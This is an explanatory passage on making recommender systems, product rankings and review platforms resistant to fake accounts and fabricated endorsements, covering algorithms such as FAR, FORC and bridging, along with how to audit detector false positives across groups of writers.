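This protection also limits honest newcomers, whose ratings count for almost nothing until some of them prove useful. Resnick and Sami show that the information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(n/c), and that any method with the same guarantee must lose about that much in the worst case. This bound grows slowly with the number of fake accounts. With c = 10, guarding against a million fake accounts instead of 10,000 raises log(n/c) from 6.9 to 11.5. But no useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, because it would have to discard everything that honest raters contribute.

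The guarantee also leaves room for profitable fraud. A seller could earn credit by rating cheap phone cables honestly for a year, then use it to falsely praise one expensive laptop. The net prediction error would stay within the limit, but buyers' losses might exceed it. The algorithm could even reward someone who fabricated praise for heart capsules, since satisfied users would agree with it.

Other designs can make manipulation harder from the start. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* finds that nearest-neighbor recommenders, which suggest what similar users liked, are highly susceptible to manipulation, and proposes relatively robust alternatives. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a method for communities whose members must decide whether to deal with one another. The method limits the damage each malicious user can do, and this guarantee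 holds simultaneously for groups of honest users with incompatible tastes.

### Learning a ranking despite fake users

Fake users can also click on products. *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2020) models a shop that learns its ranking from T visitors, F of whom are fake. Shoppers look at products from the top down and often leave before they reach the bottom. The goal is to minimize regret, the number of clicks the shop loses compared with the best possible ranking.

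Standard learning methods can fail badly even when only a few users are fake. If fake users arrive early and push a poor product to the top, real shoppers may never look at the better one below it, so the system never collects the clicks that would correct its mistake. The system's losses can then grow in proportion to T.

When the shop knows roughly how many users are fake (F), it can use an algorithm called FAR, which ranks one product above another only when the difference in their clicks is too large to be explained by chance and F fake users. If one product has 700 clicks and another has 600 after the same number of views, 50 fake users might not account for the gap, but 200 easily could, and the shop should wait for more data. FAR's regret is at most on the order of log(T) + F.

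A second algorithm, FORC, works when the shop doesn't know F. It runs about log₂(T) versions of the learning process at once (20 for a million visitors) and assigns each visitor to one at random. Each version gets half as many visitors as the one before it. The versions with fewer visitors also get fewer fakes, so they learn more slowly but make fewer mistakes. When one of them finds that one product is better than another, FORC copies that result to the busier versions and copies some of their data back. The regret is at most on the order of F × log(T).

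For a million visitors, 1,000 of them fake, these formulas give about 1,000 lost clicks for FAR and 14,000 for FORC, ignoring constant factors. But FORC did better than FAR in simulations with artificial data. If a fixed share of all visitors is fake, neither bound is very useful, because F grows with T.

Both algorithms are designed to find the ranking that real users' clicks support. They could protect a shop against click farms, but they would leave the weeping woman at the top of a feed if real people clicked on her.

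### Approval from people who usually disagree

A platform can also reward endorsements that appeal to people with different views. X uses this approach, often called bridging, in Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts and rate one another's notes. The core of the algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall average, iᵤ is how generously the user rates, and fᵤ and fₙ represent the viewpoints of the user and the note. The system fits these numbers to past ratings. It then judges the note mainly by iₙ, the approval that remains after accounting for shared viewpoints.

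The method could apply to product reviews. In a hypothetical example, 800 fans of a phone brand and 200 of its critics vote on two reviews of a phone. The first review gets approval from 90% of the fans and 30% of the critics, while the second gets 70% from both groups. A simple count ranks the first review higher, 78% to 70%. Giving the two groups equal weight ranks the second higher, 70% to 60%.

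A company that buys votes from a single group of accounts would gain less under this system. But it could set up accounts that behave like critics for a few months and then approve its reviews, and the formula has nothing comparable to c to limit the damage. A well-written fake review about an invented sister might also win approval from both fans and critics. Bridging could also disadvantage honest reviewers with unusual needs. A review saying that a blender's lid is hard to open with arthritis may help a few readers enormously and leave the rest indifferent.

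### Measuring the errors

A platform that adopts any of these methods needs to know how often it promotes fakes and how often it demotes honest people. Auditors can help measure how often it promotes fakes by planting endorsements they know are false. Since late removal accomplishes little, the most useful measure is the share of its expected views that a fake gets before the platform demotes it.

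An audit that plants only fakes would give a perfect score to a platform that demoted everything. Auditors should therefore also plant honest endorsements, including some that real buyers polished with AI, and calculate the false-positive rate for each group of writers:

false-positive rate = authentic endorsements demoted / all authentic endorsements from that group

The overall rate of wrongful demotion can hide large differences between groups of reviewers. Suppose 5% of honest reviewers write in a second language, and the platform wrongly demotes 10% of their reviews but only about 0.5% of everyone else's. The overall rate is only about 1%, yet about half of the wrongly demoted reviews come from that 5%.

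Recent studies of text detectors suggest that such differences are a risk. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. Depending on the detector, between 0% and 100% of the manuscripts were wrongly flagged as machine-written. After professional editors corrected the English, one detector's rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while another's fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. This shows that detectors respond to style, but the study had no comparison group of native speakers, so it doesn't measure how much worse non-native writers fare. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, from November 2026, cites a test of sixteen systems that were more likely to label essays by learners of English as machine-written.

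The difference may be smaller for other groups. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026), an old detector flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. The gap remained when the researchers cut all posts to the same length. They could only guess who was autistic from where people posted, and some of the posts may really have been AI-generated.

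A platform usually doesn't know which users are autistic or write in a second language, and it shouldn't try to infer this from their posts. It could instead pay people who volunteer this information to review products they own, and count how many of those reviews its system demotes.

### Why a public authenticity score would be gamed

Platforms could show an authenticity score beside every endorsement to be more transparent, but sellers would then use the score to improve their fakes. If a fabricated review has a one-in-ten chance of passing, a seller who generates 22 independent drafts has a 90% chance that at least one will pass, and AI makes the extra drafts almost free. Accounts with high scores would also become worth buying. Honest reviewers might also start writing for the score, adding details they barely remember because longer reviews seem to score higher.

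Keeping everything secret would make biased or lazy enforcement hard to detect. Jabarian and Imas propose regular public audits of detectors, similar to regulators' stress tests of banks. A platform could publish its error rates for each group and how many views planted fakes received, without letting sellers test drafts against a live score. It could also be more open about evidence that is hard to fake. For example, a seller who learns that having reviewers in common with other products looks suspicious would still have to find new people to buy the product.
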